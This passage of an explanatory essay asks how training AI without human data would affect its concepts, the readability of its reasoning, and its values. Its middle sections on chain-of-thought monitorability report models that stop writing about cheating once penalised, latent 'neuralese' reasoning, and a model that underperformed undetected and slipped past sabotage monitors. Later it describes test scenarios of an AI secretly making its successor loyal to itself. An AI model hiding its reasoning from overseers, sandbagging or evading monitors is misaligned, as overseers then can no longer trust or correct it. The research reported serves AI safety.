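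### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Probes can find only concepts that somebody has already defined. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then tried to teach them to four of the world's best players. A later version appeared in *PNAS* as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

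Their method starts from AlphaZero's search. For a given position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and other lines that it rejects. The researchers look for a vector v, a list of weights on the network's internal activity, that gives the preferred line a higher score at each step t:

v·z⁺_t > v·z⁻_t,

where z⁺ is the activity on the preferred line and z⁻ is the activity on a rejected one. Many vectors would do this, so they choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size. That usually leaves most weights at zero and picks out a small part of the activity. If the preferred line has activity (3, 1) and the rejected one has (1, 1), for example, only the first number separates them, and v needs no weight on the second. They also use a version for plans that avoid something, in which the preferred line has to score lower.

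Most vectors found this way would be useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. To test for novelty, they ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. In two late layers, AlphaZero's games produced a wider range of internal activity, and they kept vectors that drew on this extra range. To test whether a concept was teachable, they took another AI agent that didn't know the concept and trained it on positions that illustrate the concept. They kept the concept if the agent got better at such positions faster than it otherwise would have.

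Schut and colleagues turned each remaining concept into a set of chess puzzles. In one puzzle, most strong players would use a rook to continue an attack on the enemy king. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back and regroups on the other side of the board, which takes a long time but is the only way to keep its advantage. The researchers found such ideas hard to name without oversimplifying them, so they taught them through examples. The grandmasters tried some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The table gives the share of puzzles on which the grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves.

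| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 42% |
| Second | 33% | 58% |
| Third | 25% | 42% |
| Fourth | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the sample is tiny. The percentages fit tests of about 12 puzzles for each of the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would make the fourth player's gain a single puzzle. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen. There was no comparison group, so some of the gain could have come from practice, or from realising that the obvious attacking move was usually wrong. In the *PNAS* version, the results only "suggest" an improvement.

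A model's concepts may be ones people already have, ones they lack but could learn, or ones they couldn't learn. Probes give fairly good evidence that AlphaZero shares many concepts with people, and the grandmaster study gives weaker evidence that it has others that experts can learn. Neither study measures how many concepts people couldn't learn, because McGrath and colleagues looked mainly for familiar ideas, and Schut and colleagues had already discarded the concepts that failed their teachability test. Even so, the teaching didn't work for one of the concepts that passed.

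A concept might still be learnable after a failed lesson, since better examples could help. But some useful patterns could be too large for a person to use. A model might evaluate positions by adding up four hundred small features that have no simpler description. Researchers could write down the rule and check that it worked, but a grandmaster still couldn't apply it during a game. Failed lessons are likely to be more common outside chess, because these pupils were among the best players alive and already knew nearly everything about the game that could be put into words.

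### The case for convergence

AlphaZero might share human concepts because the structure of chess makes them useful. AI alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis generalises this idea. *Natural Abstractions*, a detailed review of his work, summarises the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. An abstraction here is a summary that leaves out most of the detail and keeps what is useful for predicting other things.

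The mathematical version relies on redundancy. When many parts of a system carry the same information, learners who see different parts can all find it. Suppose a room contains two hundred thermometers, each with a typical error of 1 °C, and two learners each read a different half. If the errors are independent, each learner can average its hundred readings and get within about 0.1 °C of the true temperature, so they will nearly agree. But a particular thermometer's error shows up only in its own reading, so a learner that never read that thermometer can't learn what it is. On this view, the room's temperature is a natural abstraction, unlike the error of any one thermometer.

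The review also criticises the theory's progress and its relevance to alignment, and other alignment researchers expect much less agreement between human and AI concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AI systems to have ontologies (the sets of concepts they use to describe the world) that are "fundamentally alien" to human ones, at least where it matters. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model's concepts don't map neatly onto human ones. Powerful AI systems might also converge on one another's concepts but not on ours, which may be partly a way of coping with our slow, small working memories.

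The most tested theory of convergence is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. According to this hypothesis, as models get more capable, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if one learns from pictures and another from text. It is named after Plato's idea that appearances reflect a single deeper reality.

One way to test this is to give a thousand photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model. For each photograph, researchers list the ten others that produce the most similar activity in the image model, then do the same for its caption in the language model. If the two lists for a photograph of a heron have four items in common, its score is 0.4. The researchers then average the scores for all thousand items. Other measures, called global measures, compare the whole arrangement of items inside each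 model.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can score higher on such tests for reasons that have nothing to do with agreement. Suppose the internal activity of two unrelated models consists of d numbers for each of n items. On common global measures, they will show some similarity by chance, and the amount grows roughly in proportion to d/n. Wider models have a larger d and therefore look more alike. Overlap between lists of the k nearest items is much less sensitive to this, because its chance level is

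k/(n − 1),

or about 1% for ten neighbours among a thousand items, however wide the models are. Depth causes a separate problem. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a lucky match, while two 48-layer models give 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, so that the heron might be paired with a caption about a bus. They repeated this many times, taking the best match between layers each time, to measure how much similarity arises by chance, and counted only similarity above that level. After the correction, the trend towards global agreement in larger models largely disappeared. The models still agreed on which items were near one another, but not on how far apart nearby items were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian"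 hypothesis, that models converge on these neighbour relationships.

That correction is now disputed too. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting the best match between layers can itself remove the global trend, so global convergence may still be happening. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the measures differ in what they compare as well as in whether they are local or global. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but finds no consensus on what the models are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that agreement between models wouldn't show they had found a single underlying reality, because they could share the same misleading correlations.

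The more serious problem for decoupled training is that the models in these tests learned from human data. People photograph things that interest them, usually with the subject near the middle, and write captions about the same things. An image model and a language model could agree because both learned from data that reflects what interests people. Gröger and colleagues note that earlier researchers named shared training data as one cause of convergence. So these tests can't show which concepts a model would form if it had never seen anything made by people.

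A better test would compare a model trained on human text with one trained only on program output, such as one of the small learners Cowsik and colleagues built. Researchers could give both models the same music or DNA and check whether they treat the same pieces as similar. Models that learn to predict the effects of actions would also be informative, because their predictions are corrected directly against physical events. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes the extension of the hypothesis to such models as largely unexplored.

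### Conventions that only copies of a model understand

Training without human examples can produce arbitrary differences between networks, as it did with AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times from different random starting points and looked at its reply to the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening. Two of the networks gave one standard reply a probability of 86% or more, and the other two gave a different reply about 90%. The two replies are about equally good according to chess theory, so the difference seems to be due to chance.

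This hardly matters in chess, where a good move is good whatever the opponent expects, but it matters a great deal in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. Players can give only a few hints, each about the colour or number of a partner's cards, so good players use hints to convey more than their literal meaning. Human players, for example, often use a hint about one card to mean "play this card now".

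Researchers have trained Hanabi agents by self-play, and the agents become excellent partners for their own copies. But they often play badly with people, and even with agents from another run of the same training. The reason is that any consistent code works in self-play. One pair of agents might use a hint about red to mean "discard your oldest card", while another pair uses blue. The game has five colours, and swapping them changes nothing in the rules, so a code that gives each colour its own meaning has

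5! = 120

equally good versions. If two training runs each picked a version at random, they would match once in 120 times. More training wouldn't help, because each pair already gets a nearly perfect score with its own code. Researchers can reduce the problem by training agents to avoid codes that depend on arbitrary labels, but a person's habits can still differ from what the agent expects.

Self-play has a related problem in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. If two players start equal and one's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that at least breaks even on average against any opponent. With seven players there is no such guarantee, because a player's success depends on whom the others support. An agent that researchers at Meta trained from scratch did very well in a two-player version but badly in the full game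 among agents that had learned to play as people do. It had learned how copies of itself cooperate and retaliate, but the other agents did so differently.

The researchers later did better by adding human data back. In simplified form, they trained an agent to maximise

expected score − λ · Σ π(a) log(π(a)/h(a)),

where π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and h(a) is the probability that a model of human play gives it. The sum measures how far the agent departs from human habits, and λ sets how much each departure costs. With λ at zero, the agent ignores those habits, and with a very large λ it just imitates people. A moderate setting let it improve on human play while remaining a player that people could work with, and it did very well in a tournament against them.

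Some of the strongest Go programs, which had learned mainly by self-play, lost repeatedly to a program that researchers had trained to find their weaknesses. That program otherwise played poorly, and a human amateur could learn its approach and use it to beat the strong programs. In broad terms, the strong programs misjudged whether a large group of stones was safe when the stones formed an unusual shape, and they missed a danger that an ordinary club player would have seen.

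So a model can lack a concept that people have, even in a subject where it is far better than they are. The Go programs judge the safety of groups very well in ordinary positions, and a researcher probing them there would probably conclude that they understand it as people do. The difference appears only in positions that self-play rarely produces. But human training data doesn't reliably prevent this kind of failure, since image classifiers trained on photographs taken and labeled by people also make bizarre mistakes when someone searches for them. The Go programs' defeats are therefore weak evidence that leaving out human data makes a model's concepts stranger, and better evidence that a model can agree with people on familiar cases while its concepts differ from theirs.

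### Why some concepts converge and others don't

The mismatch in Hanabi differs from the agreement in chess because different things correct the learner. A model that predicts the motion of a pendulum will make errors if it leaves out the length of the string, whoever trained it. Two models might store this information differently, one as the length and the other as the time per swing, but a fixed formula converts one into the other. The same omissions cause prediction errors in every training run, so there is reason to expect models to converge on similar physical concepts.

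A convention is correct only because other people follow it. A model trained on physics could work out that cars coming towards each other should all keep to the same side, but not that drivers in Kenya keep left, since they could just as well have kept right. The meanings of words are also conventions, as are many rules about politeness, property and what counts as a promise.

Mathematics is closer to physics, but agreeing on what is true doesn't require using the same concepts. A proof checker will accept any valid proof, including one built from intermediate ideas that no mathematician has named. Cowsik and colleagues found Fibonacci and quadratic sequences in their generator's programs, which suggests that some mathematical ideas are easy to reach from many starting points. However, their search couldn't reveal unfamiliar ideas.

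Many everyday concepts depend partly on the physical world and partly on us. Weeds are real plants, but whether a plant counts as a weed depends on what the gardener wants. The colours we see as similar depend on the three types of light receptor in a typical human eye, and a model with other sensors might group colours differently. Even if the natural abstraction hypothesis is correct about temperature and trees, we could learn little from it about whether a model would form the concept of a weed.

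If a superhuman AI researcher trained a successor on proofs, programs and laboratory measurements, the successor would probably share many of our concepts of number, energy and cause. It would probably also have unfamiliar concepts that human specialists could learn with effort. Its concepts of an insult or a reasonable request would be much less reliable, if it had them at all.

Adding some human text late in training could teach the successor what those words mean to us without necessarily changing the concepts it reasons with. In an extreme thought experiment, a model represents everything as quantum fields. No computer could run it, but in principle it could predict a philosopher's next sentence perfectly without having "philosopher" or "opinion" among its basic concepts. A real model could do something similar on a smaller scale, answering in English but planning with its own concepts.

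## Whether people can still read the model's reasoning

A model that plans with unfamiliar concepts might still write its plans in a language people know. Today's reasoning models do much of their planning in a chain of thought, and developers have people or other models read it for signs of cheating and deceit. Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning and other signals. It depends largely on human-written text, because models learned to write down their reasoning from that text.

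### Why the text is readable

A pretrained model asked for 17 × 24 may write "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68", because people write out solutions that way. RL then rewards any text that leads to 408, so the steps stay in English mainly because the model already wrote them that way and they help it reach the answer.

In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) gives two reasons why the important reasoning tends to show up in the text. Models struggle to keep information out of their reasoning even when told to, and transformers have to write hard reasoning down. A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and a result from a late layer can get back to an early one only through the next written token. A model with 100 layers can therefore take about 100 steps in a row without writing anything. To solve a problem that needs thousands of steps,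 each depending on the last, it has to write down some of its intermediate results.

Training that rewards only the outcome gives a model no direct incentive to conceal bad intentions in its reasoning, as OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) points out in *An Alien Mind*. He says OpenAI hid its first reasoning model's reasoning from users mainly to avoid pressure to supervise that reasoning.

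A reader can be less capable than the model and still catch it cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o monitor the stronger o3-mini on coding tasks. GPT-4o was far better at catching cheating when it could read o3-mini's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs.

### How training changes the text

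RL pulled models away from English before reasoning models existed. In 2017, researchers at Facebook trained two bots on human dialogues and then used RL to make them better at bargaining over books, hats and balls. When RL updated both bots, their messages drifted away from human language, so the researchers kept one fixed.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, from January 2025, is the best-known later case. DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model without first training it on examples of well-written reasoning. The model got much better at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the next version, DeepSeek added readable examples and a reward for staying in one language. The reward slightly lowered performance, so an AI researcher told only to raise the score would have a reason to remove it.

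Words can also change meaning while the language stays the same. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published transcripts in which OpenAI's o3 used words such as "disclaim", "overshadow" and "vantage" where an English speaker wouldn't. The model may have given them private meanings, or using them may have been a habit that RL never removed because it did no harm. It isn't possible to tell which from the transcripts alone.

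In a 2025 experiment, Arun Jose found that many models trained with outcome-based RL wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then gave their answers in clear prose. When he made models continue from only the readable parts, accuracy fell by about half, so the unreadable parts seem to have helped. But when a model answered the same question repeatedly, its less readable attempts weren't more accurate. The passages may therefore have contained useful steps without being a better language for reasoning than ordinary prose.

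Shorthand has a simpler cause. Every token costs money, so trainers may penalize length without intending to make the reasoning unreadable. If they subtract 0.0001 from the reward for each token, a model gains 0.1 by dropping 1,000 tokens that only a human reader needs, provided its answer stays correct.

Researchers don't agree on how to measure the loss. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) separates legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) from coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer), and uses a capable language model to grade both. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that strong graders can miss gaps, because each step can look coherent while the text skips something only a strong model can fill in. People overseeing a superhuman AI researcher would be weaker readers than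 the grader, so a high mark from another strong model wouldn't show that they could follow the researcher's reasoning.

Trainers can also make the reasoning text less reliable by trying to improve it. Baker and colleagues penalised a model when a monitor detected cheating in its reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it in its reasoning. Developers therefore try not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, but Anthropic has reported doing so by accident, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Training the final answer may have a similar effect, because the same weights produce the answer and the reasoning.

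### Reasoning that never becomes text

Latent reasoning, also called neuralese, is multi-step reasoning that stays in a model's internal numbers. In the scenario *AI 2027*, thousands of automated researchers make it practical in March 2027. The argument that they would want it concerns bandwidth. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry at most

log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits.

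The internal activity behind that token might consist of 5,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 80,000 bits, nearly 5,000 times as much as the token holds. A model that fed those numbers back into its early layers, instead of one token, could carry far more information from each step to the next. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare today's models to a person with short-term memory loss who has to write everything down.

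The comparison overstates the bottleneck. A transformer can reuse the internal activity it computed for earlier tokens, so the text isn't the only information available at the next step. But it can't send a late layer's result back to an early layer without writing a token. The 80,000 bits are also a maximum capacity, and much of that may be redundant or useless for the next step. Written tokens also have an advantage, because choosing one discards small errors in the numbers behind it, whereas a long series of latent steps could pass those errors on.

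Training is the larger obstacle because, with latent feedback, pretraining could no longer process a whole passage at once. Each position would have to wait for the vector from the previous position. Kokotajlo and colleagues guessed that this was why no leading company had adopted the method when they wrote, and they forecast that research would solve the problem by April 2027. They also acknowledged that models might still reason in mostly faithful English when AI research is first automated.

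Small experiments show that latent reasoning can work. In 2024, Hao and colleagues at Meta trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to feed its last layer's output back in as its next input. On a logic test where it helps to keep several paths open, it scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for written reasoning. On school mathematics it scored 34.1%, below the 42.9% for written reasoning but well above the 16.5% for answering immediately.

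Hao and colleagues started with written solutions and replaced the written steps with latent ones a few at a time. Without that gradual replacement, the model scored 14.4% on mathematics, no better than when it answered immediately. So in this experiment, the model learned to reason without text by starting from human-style text. A developer would need another way to teach latent reasoning to a model that had never seen such text.

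A milder method, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer, runs the same layers more than once for each token. The loop happens within a token, so the model can still process all the positions in a passage at once during training. The amount of unwritten reasoning this adds depends on how many times the layers run. In a 100-layer model, running every layer twice allows about 200 steps in a row between written tokens, while feeding back 1,000 latent thoughts would allow about 100,000.

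The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses recurrent depth, according to *Astra is hard to monitor*, which quotes the report and the replies to it. OpenAI's Pachocki replied that the depth of computation in the company's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Another OpenAI researcher, Micah Carroll, denied that the company was using neuralese. OpenAI hasn't published the architecture, so outsiders can't check these claims. Based on public information, no frontier model reasons at length in latent form, though Astra reportedly does somewhat more computation between tokens than its predecessors did.

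*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* includes Korbak's view that, among the threats to readable reasoning, a move to architectures with more latent reasoning is "probably most worrying." That ranking makes sense, because an overseer can try to decode shorthand and odd vocabulary, but would have to interpret the model's internal activity to follow latent reasoning.

### The decline in monitorability

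In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., July 2025), 41 researchers called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. They accepted that monitoring it would miss some misbehaviour, as every other known oversight method does, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect monitorability. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, so the request came partly from inside the companies that would have to follow it.

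At first the measurements looked reassuring. OpenAI and several universities tested controllability, which is how often a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". OpenAI presented the findings in March 2026 as *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. A low score suggests the model would also struggle to disguise its reasoning. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded in only 0.3% of cases when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had used the word and then used it four more times. RL seemed to reduce controllability, by more than a factor of ten over the course of training.

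Six months later, Astra reversed the trend. According to the OpenAI figures quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, it followed such instructions 60.9% of the time when its reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long. At that length, GPT-5.6 Sol managed only 16.1%, and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking just 1.7%. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also found Astra less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

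OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide one line of reasoning in ordinary text about something else, and concluded that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this because written notes can help with a forbidden task without revealing its purpose. OpenAI's conclusion holds only if Astra has to write down the incriminating part of its plan.

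Korbak said that monitors reading both reasoning and actions still worked reliably. But Astra's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, also recorded "significantly lower full-context monitorability", the measure for a monitor with access to everything. OpenAI's tests found Astra better aligned than Sol overall, so the results are more a sign that Astra is harder to monitor than that it behaves worse. However, some of the evidence for better alignment comes from reading the same reasoning.

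Three days after Astra's release, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring was "progressively diminishing". He gave three causes, which relate to human data in different ways.

A model's reasoning now mixes with its messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Trainers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too. A model trained without any human text would have the same problem once it worked with others.

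Models are also getting better at reasoning about and manipulating their own reasoning. This is linked to decoupled training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that RL and model-generated data, the two main replacements for human data, can both increase controllability. The RL finding contradicts the March result, so the effect evidently depends on the model and how developers train it. Human text may also contribute, because the web now contains many descriptions of laboratories reading their models' reasoning.

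The remaining cause Pachocki gives is that better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he measures this progress by log-perplexity, the average loss per token on text held back from training. GPT-4 reached about 0.91, the level at which written reasoning became productive, and newer models have gone below 0.8. A model that learned more from human text could do more without writing out its reasoning, so keeping human data in training doesn't protect against this cause and may strengthen it.

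The size of this effect in Astra is uncertain. The UK AI Security Institute found it by far the best GPT model at mathematics without written reasoning, but warned that the test problems might have leaked into its training data. OpenAI's staff attributed the fall in monitorability to greater intelligence rather than changes in architecture. The November study found that some architectural changes improve unwritten reasoning, but that doesn't show how much recurrent depth contributed in Astra. According to Sify, the researcher Sebastian Raschka considers the link much weaker than some headlines suggested.

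The November study predicts that models will become harder to monitor as they get more intelligent, but it relied on how well models can control their reasoning and how well they perform without writing it out, which are both imperfect proxies. Inc. Russia reports that in some separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. A small model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little. The small model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power.

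### A model that never learned a human language

All these models started with English and other human languages, and their reasoning then became somewhat less readable. A model trained without any human text would have unreadable reasoning from the start. This is a conjecture, since nobody has publicly built a general-purpose reasoning model that way, but a fairly simple argument supports it.

Imagine applying RL to a network like the one Cowsik and colleagues trained on program output, which reads and writes bytes. It can write any bytes it likes before its answer, and a verifier scores only the answer. As with the hints in Hanabi, any consistent code would work equally well, and swapping the 256 byte values around gives

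256! ≈ 10⁵⁰⁷

versions of it, all with the same reward. Nothing in the training would favour a code that people can read. Pretraining on human text breaks this tie, because the model begins RL with "therefore" already meaning roughly what it means to us.

Kottur and colleagues observed something similar in 2017 with two small networks. One received an object's shape, colour and style, and the other had to identify two of these properties by exchanging initially meaningless symbols with the first. When many symbols were available, the first network could assign a different one to each of the 64 possible objects. It used separate symbols for properties such as colour only after the researchers restricted its vocabulary and removed its memory. Limiting a channel can therefore make a private code more systematic and easier to decode, but the code still isn't English.

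The model might still produce some readable work. A theorem prover has to write its proofs in a formal language that people designed, or the proof checker will reject them. People could read each finished proof even if they couldn't tell how the model found it or why it chose that theorem.

Developers could add a human-language stage after training on program output and before RL. The model would then start RL with a habit of writing readably, as today's models do. Developers could also use an architecture that allows few steps of computation between tokens, so that the model has to write its intermediate results as text. A penalty for departing from human writing, like the one that kept Meta's Diplomacy agent close to human play, would discourage private codes. It wouldn't guarantee that familiar words kept their usual meanings, and calculating it would take a model of human writing, which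 requires some human data.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a way to restore some of what training has damaged. They reward reasoning that is informative about the model's own output. The standard measure of this is mutual information, the average of

log₂ [p(output | question, reasoning) / p(output | question)].

If the reasoning raises the probability of the output from 20% to 80%, it provides 2 bits of information about the output. Monitorability improved in all three models that had been deliberately made harder to monitor, including one with compressed reasoning. The method doesn't use a monitor during training, so it avoids teaching the model to satisfy one. But those models already knew a human language. A private code could score as highly as English by this measure alone, so the method wouldn't teach a human language to a model that didn't know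 one.

*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) proposes the remaining option, which is to train another model to translate the reasoning into text that overseers can monitor. Developers would need to train this translator on examples of reasoning paired with correct descriptions, which are hard to get if nobody can read the reasoning. The translator could also learn to write plausible English that leaves out important parts of the reasoning. Developers could test for this by having someone predict the original model's next actions from the translation alone and counting how often the predictions are right.

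## What becomes of values learned from human text

An overseer who can't read a model's reasoning has to rely more on its motives. Today's models get much of the material for those motives from human text, where they learn what honesty is and encounter many honest and dishonest people, but also learn about blackmail and revenge. A successor trained without human text would miss all of this, and researchers disagree about how much that would matter.

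### Characters learned in pretraining

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that pretraining teaches language models to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. On this view, later training selects and refines one of these characters, a helpful assistant, and someone chatting with Claude is mostly dealing with that character.

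The idea explains some odd experimental results. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests, the models also began expressing a desire to harm people. Nothing in the code mentions harming anyone, but a programmer who secretly plants security holes is more likely than most to be malicious. Training may work roughly like Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible character:

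P(character | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | character) · P(character).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant is 95% likely to be careful, 4% likely to be careless and 1% likely to be malicious, and that these characters would plant a security hole in 1%, 20% and 60% of programs, respectively. Seeing one insecure program raises the probability of malice from 1% to 26%, and seeing a second raises it to 68%. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would have written it, and the probabilities would hardly change. This is consistent with experiments in which models trained on the same code, but with requests for the security holes, don't become broadly malicious.

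Researchers studying GPT-4o found a pattern of activity inside the model that strongly controls this spread of bad behaviour. The same pattern responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Marks and colleagues warn that patterns inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones created later, which may bias the available evidence towards their theory. They also think a strict Bayesian account of training is somewhat too strong.

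Decoupled training could leave a network with no honest assistant for later training to select, and no malicious programmer either. If the network is pretrained only on program output, both characters start with a probability of zero, and under Bayes' rule they stay at zero. RL could still make the network pursue goals. Marks and colleagues point out that AlphaZero learned to do so without any human characters to draw on.

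Marks and colleagues don't know how much of a current model's behaviour the assistant character explains. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message about a coin toss that would decide whether the model got a task it preferred or a harmful one. It wrote the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time, even though it was writing as the user, not the assistant. The pretrained version showed little preference. They expect that much more RL could create goals outside any character, but they hadn't found their theory less useful during 2025, when developers scaled up RL considerably.

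### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

If models take their character from the text they are trained on, changing that text should change their character. Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary data, mostly web text. For another, they removed most documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the pretraining data. Two more were trained on the ordinary data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI behaves well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

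In the test, each model chose between two actions in 4,174 situations. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the current model. The synthetic documents covered the situations taken from articles but not those taken from textbooks. The table gives the share of bad choices before any fine-tuning.

| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
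|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI-related documents removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model choosing at random would score 50%, so the 45% in the first row looks more like no clear preference than malice. The fall to 6% on the textbook questions is encouraging because the added documents didn't cover those situations. Adding good examples worked better than removing bad ones, perhaps because many of the good examples show an AI considering the wrong action and rejecting it.

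Tice and colleagues then gave all the models the same fine-tuning for helpfulness and safety. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. The documents also reduced bad choices when the researchers added them only in roughly the last 1% of pretraining. After fine-tuning, that model made the bad choice 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on them throughout.

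But after later training, the model with extra documents about badly behaved AI unexpectedly made fewer bad choices than the ordinary model, possibly because those documents made bad behaviour easier for fine-tuning to target. The added documents also didn't prevent the broad misbehaviour that training on insecure code causes. Because pretraining is expensive, Tice and colleagues trained each model only once, so they couldn't measure how much of the difference was due to chance.

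Language models wrote all the added documents, so people don't have to write the text that teaches a model good conduct. But the models trained on those documents had also learned from hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text, which could have taught them what it means to deceive a supervisor. The experiment doesn't show that the same documents would work on a model without that background.

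OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) followed up with a more capable model and had less encouraging results. The researchers trained copies of a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 of the good documents, 230,000 of the bad ones, or neither. They then applied RL for mathematics and coding, without safety training. On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still differed in the expected direction, though by less. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good documents and the one trained on bad documents behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. When the models worked as agents, the researchers found no significant overall difference between the three.

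So the good documents mostly affected behaviour in situations like those they described. OpenAI suggests that both good and bad documents might make alignment more salient to the model, which could explain why even the bad ones sometimes helped. The researchers also acknowledge that they tried only one type of document, and perhaps too few.

Anthropic reports better results with a broader approach. It trains Claude on documents that reflect its constitution (a written account of how Claude should behave), on conversations that demonstrate the constitution's principles, and on varied RL tasks. *Teaching Claude why* reports that each part reduces misbehaviour on tests kept out of training. Anthropic was measuring its own product, but the results suggest that OpenAI's negative result may not apply to every kind of document. Anthropic also traces much of the harmful behaviour it had seen in its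 agents to the pretrained model, which later training hadn't sufficiently corrected, so human text is a source of bad conduct as well as good.

### Whether human-like motives would last

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think human data offers little protection in the long run. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that training on human data makes human concepts more prominent in a model's thinking, but say this "doesn't help much". They compare it to asking monkeys at typewriters for only the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting their typing errors, which improves the monkeys' chances enormously but still leaves them hopeless.

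They argue that training produces a tangle of drives, some of which may be loosely related to kindness without being what we mean by it. Once an AI becomes far more capable, they expect it to pursue those drives in ways we wouldn't want, because caring about people in exactly the right way is a very narrow target. If they're right, training without human data would give up a small advantage that probably wouldn't have saved us.

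In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks that AI systems may well have strange motives, but that this needn't lead to catastrophe. An image classifier that mistakes an altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus doesn't recognize objects the way we do, but it can still be reliable on ordinary pictures. Similarly, an AI with strange motives would behave strangely on some inputs, but this would be catastrophic only if it happened on the inputs that matter and involved seizing power.

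Carlsmith also argues that an AI would need perfect values only if developers meant to give it unlimited power, and he notes that a human with that much power would be dangerous too. He would rather have developers build systems that follow instructions safely and help people handle the next generation of AI. Such a system could refuse to do something immoral without resisting correction or shutdown.

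Carlsmith also thinks training an AI differs in an important way from evolution, which pessimists often use as an analogy. Natural selection favoured animals that left more descendants, but those animals had no concept of genetic fitness that could become a motive. A model pretrained on human text has concepts like goodness and obedience, so training could build its motives around them. Decoupled training would take away much of this advantage. His broader argument would still apply, because an AI doesn't need human-like motives to follow instructions safely. But the developer would have to find another way to teach it what a person means by an instruction.

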